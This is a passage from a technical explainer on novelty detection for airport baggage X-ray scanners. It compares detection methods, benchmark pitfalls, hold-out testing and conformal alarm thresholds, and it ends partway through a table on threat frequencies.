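Most scanners are trained on thousands of images, not millions, and those images cover a narrow subject. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, ran a comparison under similar conditions, using 8,527 photographs of apple leaves in five classes (four diseases and "healthy"). All the networks were ResNet-18s initialized with ImageNet weights. The outliers were 1,600 photographs of other things, and the test images showed cars, textures and flowers.

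| Training and score | Outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure, softmax | 1,600 | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy training, energy | 1,600 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra class for outliers | 1,600 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
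| WOODS | 1,600, unlabelled | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 91.6% |

The ordinary network was worse than chance at flagging flowers as unfamiliar because it was usually more confident about a flower than about a leaf. Replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class nearly doubled the AUROC on flowers without training on any outliers. These outputs don't have to add up to one, so all five can be low.

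Energy training, which Liu and colleagues proposed along with the energy score, penalises a familiar image whose energy is above one margin and an outlier whose energy is below another. With margins of −8 and −3, a familiar bag at −6 receives a penalty of (−6 + 8)² = 4, an outlier at −5 also receives a penalty of 4, and an outlier at −2 receives none. Shah set the margins at the median energies that the ordinary network gave to held-out leaves and held-out outliers.

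WOODS uses the unlabelled images that every scanner collects in normal use, which are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar. It trains the network to reject as many of them as possible while keeping classification errors and false alarms on known familiar images below fixed limits. However, half of Shah's mixture was unfamiliar, whereas stun guns might appear in one bag in a million.

The extra class gave nearly perfect results, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that a "reject" class performed worse than their own method. Shah sets the extra class aside as an approximate upper bound because it uses labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy training used the same 1,600 pictures. A more likely explanation for the results is that the test was easy. Any method that can separate close-up photographs of leaves from other photographs would do well, and no test set contained a leaf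 with an unknown disease, which would be the equivalent of a stun gun in an ordinary suitcase. The results are good evidence that a small specialised classifier can learn to reject misrouted images.

### One-class training

An operator who has no example outliers can train a second model on scans of harmless bags alone. In one-class training, a network φ turns each scan x into a list of numbers, and training pulls these lists towards a fixed centre c by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖². The novelty score of a new scan is its squared distance from c. The training scans don't need class labels, but the operator needs to be confident that the bags in them are harmless.

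The network can minimise the loss by ignoring its input and outputting the centre c for every scan. Every bag then scores zero, with or without a stun gun, so the scores are useless for detection. Designers can prevent this by fixing c away from zero and removing the constant offsets from the layers, so that the network cannot output c without using the image.

A milder form of the problem remains, because training shrinks every difference between harmless bags, and a stun gun may differ from them in the same ways. The near-perfect results on the usual one-class tests come from normal sets that show a single kind of object. Harmless luggage is far more varied, which is a problem for both a single centre and the class mean in the Mahalanobis score.

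### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training on images of harmless bags minimises the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy, and this difference becomes the novelty score. Because the decoder has been trained only on ordinary luggage, it should make a poor copy of a stun gun. The pixels with the largest errors also show an officer where to look.

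*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows why an autoencoder may reproduce an unfamiliar image well. Suppose each image has only two pixels, the training images lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the autoencoder compresses each image to a single number. The best encoder takes the average of the two pixels, and the decoder outputs that average twice. The image (2, 3) comes back as (2.5, 2.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. The image (100, 100) comes back with no error, although it is far from anything in training.

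Bouman and Heskes prove that the same holds for any linear autoencoder. With a code of d numbers, such a network learns the d directions along which the training images vary most, and it exactly reproduces every image on the flat surface through those directions. The error stays at zero however far an image on this surface is from the training data. They also prove that nonlinear networks with ReLU can fail in the same way on the diagonal example, and they found this failure in experiments on more complicated data. The networks also made good copies of points in the gaps between clusters of training data. A stun gun could fall into such a gap, since its casing, battery and wiring resemble those of shavers and torches.

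Bouman and Heskes report that the failures persist even when the code is short enough, although shortening it is the usual advice. They also discuss other researchers' fixes, such as a memory module that limits the decoder to patterns from training but makes copies of normal images much worse. GANomaly, which researchers have tried on baggage X-rays, relies on the decoder and also compares the codes of the original and the copy, but distances between codes were also unreliable in Bouman and Heskes's experiments.

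Newer methods make the copying harder. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes some that add noise to the image and then restore it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. If there is too little noise, the stun gun stays visible and the model can restore it, but too much noise also erases harmless details, and errors in restoring them can trigger false alarms.

### Generative density models

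A density model estimates how probable each image is under the training distribution. Unfamiliar images should be improbable, so the novelty score is the negative log-likelihood, usually divided by the number of pixels.

In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a convolutional network that predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles. When they tested it on photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 15.8%. This means that in about 84 of 100 random pairs of a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, the model assigned the house number the higher probability. Reversing the sign of the score would not have solved this, because the original score gave AUROCs of 74.8% for scenes and 69.4% for textures.

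One explanation is that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level detail. A smooth image is easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever it shows, and photos of house numbers often have large areas of nearly uniform colour. If this holds for X-rays, a model could assign a higher likelihood to a half-empty bag containing a stun gun than to a densely packed suitcase.

Another explanation is that probability density differs from probability mass. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each followed a standard bell curve, the image with the highest density would be the one with every number at zero, a plain grey square. Yet practically every image drawn from this distribution would lie about √3072, or 55, units away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. An image can therefore have a very high density even though the distribution almost never produces images like it.

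The repairs follow from these explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their model further with outliers, using a loss that pushes the likelihood of outliers below that of familiar images. This raised the AUROC on house numbers to 75.8% and the average over eight test sets from 65.8% to 83.7%, but the AUROC on CIFAR-100 reached only 68.5%. The survey describes later methods that also estimate whether the region around an image holds a non-negligible share of the probability, or that penalise images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. These methods address the second explanation directly, but the need for them shows that likelihood alone is not a reliable novelty score, which removes the main attraction of the approach.

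### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Classifiers trained on the same scans from different random starting weights will mostly agree on familiar bags, because they have all been fitted to similar examples. They may disagree on an item missing from the training scans, such as a stun gun. Their disagreement can therefore serve as a novelty score, distinct from ordinary uncertainty about how to classify a familiar item.

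Mutual information is high only when classifiers disagree. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies, where entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Suppose two classifiers both give a pair of folded scissors 50% for "knife" and 50% for "scissors". The average prediction and each separate one have an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. For another object, one classifier gives 100% to "knife" and the other gives 100% to "scissors". The average still has an entropy of 0.69, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. However, the classifiers may all make the same mistake, and in the bird and insect tests disagreement outperformed maximum logit only for the most distant organisms.

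A Bayesian network reaches a similar result with one round of training. It learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, so every random draw from these ranges gives a slightly different classifier. Training starts from a prior, an assumption about the weights that matters most when data is scarce.

This makes the approach interesting for scanners, since an operator may have only a few hundred labelled scans of a weapon or from a new machine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared ordinary and Bayesian networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Each Bayesian network's results were averaged over 500 sampled sets of weights. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

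| Score | MNIST, 1,000 training images: ordinary | Bayesian | CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images: ordinary | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the probabilities | 73.3% | 91.8% | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Maximum logit | 50.4% | 93.5% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Nearest neighbours among logits | 85.4% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, adjusted for class | 87.0% | 93.8% | 90.3% | 90.9% |

The Bayesian network's gains on digits are large, and better classification explains only part of them. With 1,000 images, it was also the more accurate classifier, at 95.2% against 88.3% for the ordinary network. With 5,000 images, the two had nearly equal accuracy, but the Bayesian network still averaged 96.4% with maximum logit, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Switching to the class-adjusted nearest-neighbour score recovered most of that difference, bringing the ordinary network to 94.0%.

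The CIFAR-10 results are closer to what a scanner operator would see, because both networks there started from ImageNet weights. The best Bayesian score beat the best ordinary one by only about two points. Mutual information, the pure measure of disagreement, fell to 68.7%, which Raina and Schmah attribute to an overly simple prior. They did not test an ensemble of separately trained networks. The computation time is manageable, at up to 0.12 seconds per image against 0.03 for the ordinary networks, but on this evidence an operator who can start from pretrained weights has little reason to expect a large improvement.

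### Pretrained and vision-language models

General-purpose features from broad pretraining work well for filtering out misrouted images, but the comparison by Yang, Kar and colleagues showed that they work poorly for detecting new classes within a single field. Vision-language models such as CLIP instead compare images with text. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures makes the lists similar when picture and text belong together. To build a detector, the operator writes a description for each class, such as "an X-ray image of a knife", and measures how similar each bag's scan is to each description. A scan that fits none of them well gets a high novelty score. This method requires no training scans, although a few labelled examples can improve the match.

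This is awkward for baggage because "clear" is not the name of an object. The operator would have to list the ordinary contents of luggage, and anything left off the list would raise an alarm. Adding "stun gun" to the list is easy and may work, but the system is then searching for a known class. CLIP was also trained mainly on photographs, so it may not handle X-ray images well without further training on them. STING-BEE takes that approach for baggage.

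It is also hard to know whether an object is new to such a model. Photographs of stun guns are common on the web, so a model trained on web images has very probably processed some. That may help an operator catch stun guns, but success on an object from the pretraining data is no evidence that the model can detect a newly designed weapon.

Earlier exposure does not guarantee detection either. Shah's ordinary leaf classifier started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet includes several classes of car. Yet after further training on leaves, its softmax score detected cars with an AUROC of only 48.2%, about the same as guessing. "Unseen" therefore has to be defined as absent from the list of classes, from the operator's training scans, or from the pretraining data. The operator controls only the first two. When a model's makers do not publish its pretraining data, the safest test objects are ones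 that did not exist when they collected it or that staff build for the test.

### Options by available data

| What the operator has | Option | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class names but no scans | Vision-language model | Needs a name for everything harmless, and may know little about X-rays |
| Harmless bags without labels | One-class model or autoencoder | Luggage is too varied for one centre, and the decoder may copy a weapon well |
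| Harmless bags without labels | Density model | Can rate smooth unfamiliar scans as more probable than familiar ones |
| A few hundred to a few thousand labelled scans | Bayesian network, starting from pretrained weights | Small gain once the ordinary network is pretrained too |
| Many labelled scans | Separate output per class, or several classifiers compared for disagreement | All outputs or classifiers can make the same mistake |
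| Labelled scans and a large unlabelled archive | WOODS | Real novelties may be too rare in the archive to learn from |
| Labelled scans and varied outliers from the same machines | Outlier exposure or energy training | Works best on novelty that resembles the outliers |
| Labelled scans of the new object itself | An additional class in the classifier | Covers that object only |

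## Testing a detector on novelty it has not seen

Whichever option the operator chooses, the detector has to work on objects that nobody anticipated, so researchers can't collect them for a test. They use images from outside the training distribution as stand-ins. How well the results predict performance on a real stun gun depends on which stand-ins they chose and whether any of those images influenced the detector.

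### One dataset as familiar, others as unfamiliar

The usual test treats one public dataset as familiar and several others as unfamiliar. OpenOOD v1.5 supplies fixed image sets for this test, and papers on new methods, such as *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still use them.

In the ImageNet version, 45,000 ImageNet photographs serve as familiar test images. The near group is SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group is iNaturalist (plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (miscellaneous objects). In the CIFAR-10 version, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, and scenes.

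Many detectors have constants that need tuning, and some early papers tuned them on images from the test sets. Zhang and colleagues reserve separate images for tuning, 5,000 familiar and 1,763 unfamiliar in the ImageNet version. They also require that the outlier classes used for training, tuning and testing do not overlap. The first version of OpenOOD had no such rule, so a network trained with outliers could be tested on the same classes, which made the task ordinary classification.

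### Full-spectrum testing

A standard test contains no familiar objects with a changed appearance. Flagging every bag from a new machine would therefore not lower a detector's score, although it would make the detector useless in a lane with that machine.

The full-spectrum setting of OpenOOD v1.5 corrects this by adding three collections to the familiar images while keeping the unfamiliar images the same. The first has 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, the second shows ImageNet classes in different styles, and the third has newly collected photographs of the same classes.

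Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near novelty. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into broader categories, had the smallest loss, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

Some of these false alarms would be useful in practice. The classifier was 54.4% accurate on the enlarged familiar set, compared with 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images, so it mislabelled nearly half of the images the detector was supposed to accept. An alarm on a mislabelled image counts as an error in the test, but an operator may prefer the alarm to a wrong label.

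Full-spectrum testing suits the baggage specification, under which a slightly different rendering should not trigger an alarm for a single bag. The operator also needs to see the scores from the altered scans separately, to check that a faulty machine would raise the lane's running average.

### Results from 2023

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. The table gives AUROCs for some of them, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

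| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

No method was best on every benchmark. ASH was the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet but one of the worst on CIFAR-10. On near novelty in ImageNet, years of work had improved results by about two points over the softmax baseline. Training the classifier on more heavily altered copies of its images helped more. A ResNet-50 trained with one such method, AugMix, and using ASH as its detector reached 82.2% on near novelty.

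### VarRatio and the results of 2026

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, ran eleven detectors on the same ImageNet test sets. One of them, VarRatio, is their own. Mahalanobis++ uses only the smallest of an image's squared distances d_c from the class means, whereas VarRatio also uses their variance across the classes:

S(x) = log(min d_c) − log(Var d_c)

Suppose one bag's squared distances from the four class means are 6, 10, 14 and 18, and another's are 6, 7, 8 and 7. Mahalanobis++ gives both bags a score of 6. The variance of the squared distances is 20 for the first bag and 0.5 for the second, so VarRatio gives them scores of log(6/20) = −1.2 and log(6/0.5) = 2.5. The second bag is about equally far from every class, as might be expected of an object that belongs to none of them.

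VarRatio has no constant to tune. An earlier score, MahaVar, subtracts α times the variance from the smallest distance, and the best α depends on the scale of the distances. For two ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, the best values of α were 0.0761 and 0.0073. In VarRatio, multiplying all the distances by 4 lowers every image's score by log 4, so the ranking doesn't change.

The next table gives AUROCs for near and far novelty on the six convolutional networks in the comparison, averaged across the test sets. V1 and V2 are the two ResNet-50s.

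| Network | Energy, near / far | Mahalanobis++, near / far | VarRatio, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.2% / 87.5% | 69.3% / 90.3% | 73.8% / 93.8% |
| ResNet-50 V1 | 75.9% / 88.8% | 72.3% / 93.4% | 76.9% / 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 54.5% / 51.2% | 80.9% / 92.0% | 81.1% / 92.2% |
| MobileNetV3-L | 72.9% / 89.5% | 63.7% / 77.5% | 72.4% / 87.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.8% / 52.5% | 82.1% / 92.3% | 82.7% / 92.7% |
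| ConvNeXtV2-B | 86.6% / 92.9% | 91.1% / 96.8% | 91.2% / 96.8% |

Zhang and colleagues also used ResNet-50 V1, so the two tables can be compared, apart from small differences in the far sets. VarRatio scored 76.9% on near novelty and 95.7% on far novelty, no better than the 78.2% and 95.7% that ASH reached in 2023, although VarRatio, unlike ASH, needed no tuning. On this network, three more years of research on scoring formulas have hardly improved the detection of near novelty.

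ConvNeXtV2-B gave the best results, but they may overstate how well it detects unknown objects, because its pretraining data, ImageNet-21K, is also the source of the SSB-hard classes. Even with this network, VarRatio missed 48.6% of the SSB-hard images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 85.0% for ResNet-50 V1.

The evidence for VarRatio is weaker outside ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, averaged over six architectures, it had the highest AUROC overall but reached only 76.5% on near novelty, compared with 78.6% for maximum logit. Lee and Kang also tested it only with 100 and 1,000 classes. With the baggage scanner's four classes, the variance would be computed from only four numbers and might be less informative.

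### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

A dataset chosen to be unfamiliar often contains classes the network was trained on. When Yang and colleagues built the first version of OpenOOD, they removed 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images that showed CIFAR-10 classes. For CIFAR-100, they removed 2,502.

Contamination of this kind makes a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of truly unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate, but a fifth of the images labelled unfamiliar are familiar. It flags only about 5% of those, so its measured detection rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 5% = 65%. Contamination can also change which detector scores highest, because it lowers the score of a detector that correctly accepts the mislabelled images.

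*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) found that cleaning 11 datasets of unfamiliar images commonly paired with ImageNet lowered FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2% on average (lower is better under either definition). The drop ranged from 0.7 points on a set of plants to 25.1 points on a set called Species. Almost half of the apparent error therefore came from the test sets rather than the detectors.

The same problem can arise in baggage screening if a test bag labelled "unfamiliar" contains an object that was common in the training scans. The opposite labelling error occurs if an "ordinary" test bag contains an unnoticed stun gun, because a correct alarm is then counted as a false one.

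### Differences that give the dataset away

Other flaws make detectors look better than they are. LSUN-R and TIN-R, two sets of shrunken photographs used in the original tests of ODIN, contain obvious processing artefacts. A detector can use these artefacts to separate them from CIFAR images without responding to the objects. Zhang and colleagues excluded both sets because they make detection trivial. They found that several of the more than 100 papers they surveyed had used problematic data of this kind.

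To avoid such clues, the familiar and unfamiliar images should come from the same source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 meet this condition because both are subsets of one larger collection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. None of the 21 post-hoc detectors it tested had an FPR95 below 64.4% on these images with any of the classifiers. For one large transformer, the average FPR95 was 21.2% on the other datasets and 65.0% on this one. The other datasets could contain clues to their source, or these images could show harder content, but the figures do not show which explains the gap.

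A baggage test would have this flaw if the ordinary scans came from an airport and the stun gun scans came from a manufacturer's laboratory. The detector could score perfectly by responding to traces the laboratory's scanner left in the images. Software that inserts pictures of weapons into clean scans may leave similar traces.

### Rankings that change with the network

Even a clean test on one network may not show which score to use on another. In the results above, the energy score worked reasonably well on ResNet-50 V1 but was close to chance on V2, which has the same architecture. Its average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% across Lee and Kang's eleven ImageNet networks.

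Test results also depend on chance in training. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports results for ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 in the same way from different random starting weights. With the softmax score, the false positive rate on images of house numbers ranged from 65.2% to 77.8%, and the ranking of detectors could change from one network to another. A published advantage of a point or two from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

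*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolated the effect of training by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but each with a different strategy. No detector was best for every network. More accurate networks generally gave better detection, but only up to a point. Training methods that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images, slightly lowered the average AUROC.

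In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in these changes by comparing 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. They trained VGG-13 five times for each combination of three loss functions and four small datasets. They used rank tests to find the group of scores that did not differ significantly from the best. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the familiar one in CLIP's feature space.

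On VGG-13, softmax-type scores were best at finding misclassified familiar images. Energy and maximum logit were strongest on the near datasets. On the middle and far datasets, the leading scores were mostly those that measure how closely a feature vector matches a class average or how far it lies from the boundaries between classes. This order broadly held for all three loss functions, although with Deep Gamblers, Mahalanobis was also in the leading group on far datasets. On the transformer, the scores that tended to do best were instead those that measure how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

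"Near" is a looser label here than in OpenOOD. The unfamiliar images were scenes, textures and house numbers, most of which OpenOOD counts as far novelty, and they included the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues exclude. The energy score's advantage on near datasets may therefore not extend to detecting a stun gun in an ordinary suitcase.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link which scores work best to the shape of the feature space, especially how tightly each class clusters and how well the clusters line up with the weights of the last layer. They used eight such measurements on the training images to predict a shortlist of suitable scores. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks also worked on ResNet-18s, where the best score on its list came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest fixed score did. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, its shortlists did about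 as well as random ones of the same length. An operator cannot yet rely on such measurements to choose a score and has to test the scores on the actual scanner.

### Holding out a whole dataset

The operator's own test can also mislead if the detector learns from examples of novelty. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little argued in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019) that tests with only two datasets give optimistic results, since the outliers a detector meets in use may differ from those it learned from. They proposed a third dataset for the final test and found that existing detectors had low accuracy on realistic images.

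Lee and Kang measured how large this optimism is. They split the familiar test images into halves A and B, and split each unfamiliar dataset in two as well. Each fitted detector then went through two tests, illustrated here with Textures:

1. In the usual test, they fitted the detector to half A and the first half of Textures, and tested it on half B and the second half of Textures.
2. In the hold-out test, they fitted it to half A and the first halves of all the other unfamiliar datasets, and tested it on exactly the same images as before.

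The usual test prevents the detector from memorising individual images, but the detector can still learn to recognise Textures as a dataset. Lee and Kang call the difference between the two results the inflation. For ImageNet, they averaged it over five unfamiliar datasets and 11 public networks; for CIFAR-100, they averaged it over six datasets and six architectures, each trained three times. The figures are AUROCs.

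| What they fitted | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, set on a designated validation dataset | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, set on the dataset being tested | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Weights for 13 novelty measures | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
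| Linear fit on the whole feature vector | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| Small neural network on the feature vector | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit seemed to beat VarRatio by almost ten points, but its lead fell to 2.5 points when the unfamiliar images came from a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the same test left it six points behind VarRatio, which had not been trained on unfamiliar images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of unfamiliar images that the linear fit missed rose from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100 when the dataset was new.

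Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset did not inflate the results. This supports the common practice of tuning one number that way, although the designated dataset is also one of the test sets in each benchmark. The tuning also gained almost nothing over VarRatio.

### Why the fitted detectors failed

The number of adjustable parameters explains little of the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the same 13 measures as input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The reported AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC fell slightly, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

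The inflation was larger on every network when the detector could tell which class an image was close to. Lee and Kang fitted one detector to an image's distances from all the classes in their normal order, and another to the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Sorting the distances reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100.

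In baggage scanning, a detector fitted to stun guns might learn that an object is new if it is fairly close to "handgun" and far from "scissors". This rule would help with other stun guns, but a box cutter would not fit it because it lies closer to "knife".

For linear detectors, the inflation has a simple geometric form. Let Δ be the displacement in feature space from the average familiar image to the average image of the unfamiliar dataset, measured in units that account for the spread of the features. The usual test lets the detector look along Δ itself. The hold-out test makes it look along the average displacement of the other datasets, which lies at an angle θ to Δ. The loss of separation is

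‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

With a displacement of length 2 and an angle of 60°, the separation falls from 2 to 1. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, that lowers the AUROC from 92% to 76%. Across 274 combinations of network and input on ImageNet, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

Fitting the detector to more kinds of novelty improved its performance on kinds it had not seen. With class distances in their normal order, the held-out AUROC on ImageNet rose from 84.8% when the detector learned from one other dataset to 90.1% with four. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 67.0% with one to 76.1% with five. Both scores were still rising at the largest number of datasets tested, so an operator who trains with outliers should favour many kinds of object over many scans of a few kinds.

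The study covers only two benchmarks, and its version of Tiny ImageNet still contains the images that overlap with CIFAR-100. The overlap affects one of the six CIFAR-100 test sets, but it does not change the conclusion because the inflation was positive on all six.

### A test for the baggage scanner

The operator can apply the same principle to objects, machines and airports. Staff first collect a dozen or more kinds of object that are absent from the training scans. They sort these into near and far novelty by how closely each resembles a known weapon or common luggage. They do this before anyone computes a score, because sorting by score would make near novelty harder to detect by definition. As in the earlier check on stun guns, every scanner and site should supply scans of ordinary bags with and without the objects.

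The test then leaves out one part of the data at a time:

| Held out in turn | Test scans | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of object | Ordinary bags with and without it | Detection of new content |
| One scanner | All bags from that scanner | False alarms from changed appearance, and detection despite it |
| One collection site | All bags from that site | The effect of different luggage and packing |
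| One of each together | The held-out object, on the held-out scanner, at the held-out site | The closest match to a first encounter |

Held-out scans must not be used to train the classifier, compute class means, choose the score, or set its constants and threshold. Testing on held-out scanners or sites therefore requires retraining the classifier for each one. If the vendor does not allow retraining, the network may already have been trained on scans from the "new" machine, which would make the result too favourable. If each site has only one scanner, the test cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the luggage unless staff move a machine to another site.

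Ordinary bags from the held-out scanner count as familiar, as in full-spectrum testing. The operator should report their false-alarm rate separately, because averaging it with the rates from other machines could hide a lane where the detector is unusable. The operator should also report separate detection rates for near and far novelty, and another for the bags that the classifier labelled "clear". If staff compare several novelty scores, they should keep a few kinds of object out of the comparison and use them only once, to test the score they choose.

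Small numbers make these rates uncertain. If the detector flags a share p of n independent scans, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a detector catches 16 of 20 stun guns, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 58% to 92%. Even if it catches all 20, its miss rate could still be almost 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 scans without a miss.

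Repeated scans of the same object are correlated, so 200 scans of four stun guns contain far less information than one scan each of 200 different stun guns. With 50 scans of each of the four and a correlation of 0.3 between scans of the same one, the 200 scans contain as much information as about 200/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or 13, independent scans. The operator should therefore acquire more stun gun models before making more scans of the same four.

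The number of kinds of object limits the precision of the result even more. Suppose the detection rates for six held-out kinds are 90%, 85%, 70%, 60%, 35% and 20%. The average is 60%, but the 95% interval for the average over all such kinds is about 31% to 89%, however many scans there are of each. The rate for a seventh kind could be almost anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the report should list the rate for each kind separately, starting with the lowest.

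## Setting the alarm threshold and handling the alarms

The held-out tests give a detection rate only after the operator sets a threshold, which also determines how many ordinary bags are flagged for staff to handle. Nobody knows how future threats will score, so the operator has to set the threshold using the scores of ordinary bags.

### A threshold from ordinary bags

The operator sets aside a calibration set of ordinary scans that were not used to train the classifier or fit the score. The detector scores each of these scans. To flag 5% of ordinary bags, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 5% of the calibration scans exceed, which is the 95% quantile.

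In theory, as Dietterich explained in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021), unlabelled scans from daily operation could supply the quantile of novel scores needed to guarantee a detection rate. If a share α of these scans is novel, then

F_novel(s) = (F_unlabelled(s) − (1 − α) × F_ordinary(s)) / α

where each F is the share of scans of that kind scoring at or below s. Dividing by a small α magnifies every sampling error. Dietterich gives a sample size that guarantees the detection rate to within a margin ε with probability 1 − δ:

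n > ½ × ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Guaranteeing a target detection rate for novel scans, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, requires about 315,000 scans if one scan in ten is novel. If ten in a million are novel, it requires about 35 trillion. A baggage operator can't collect that many, so it has to settle for controlling false alarms.

### The conformal p-value

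A conformal p-value expresses how unusual a score is compared with the calibration set. For n calibration scans and a new scan with novelty score s, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The five familiar bags from the earlier example scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.75. With these as the calibration set, a new bag scoring 0.50 gets p = (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33, and one scoring 0.80 gets 1/6, or 0.17. The operator chooses a level t and flags every bag with p ≤ t.

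*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guarantee, using scores with the opposite sign. If the new bag is familiar, the probability that p ≤ t is at most t, because its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the calibration scores. This holds for any scoring formula and any network. It doesn't ensure that unfamiliar bags are detected, since a detector that assigned scores at random would have the same guarantee.

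The guarantee assumes that the calibration scans and the new scan are independent draws from one distribution. Calibration scans taken on one machine in February don't meet this assumption when the new scan comes from another machine, or from the same machine in summer, when the luggage is different.

With n calibration scans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 999 scans, this is 0.001, and a bag gets it only by scoring above all 999. If the operator sets the threshold t below 0.001 with that many scans, the detector never raises an alarm. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration scans.

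Bates and colleagues also warn that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and can fail for a single "unlucky" set. With 999 scans and t = 0.001, the threshold depends only on the highest calibration score, so there is a 13.5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is more than double the target and a 5% chance that it is more than triple. With 9,999 scans and the same t, the operator can be 95% sure that the rate is below 1.6 in 1,000. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that stay valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but using them sometimes lowers the detection rate.

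### Ten threats in a million bags

The frequency of unseen threats matters as much as the detector's error rates. Airports don't know this frequency, so the following calculation assumes 10 unseen threats in a million bags. It also assumes that a scanner handles 1,800 bags an hour, a figure from a scanner at Maastricht.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
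| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Threats caught per million bags | 9.5 | 6 |
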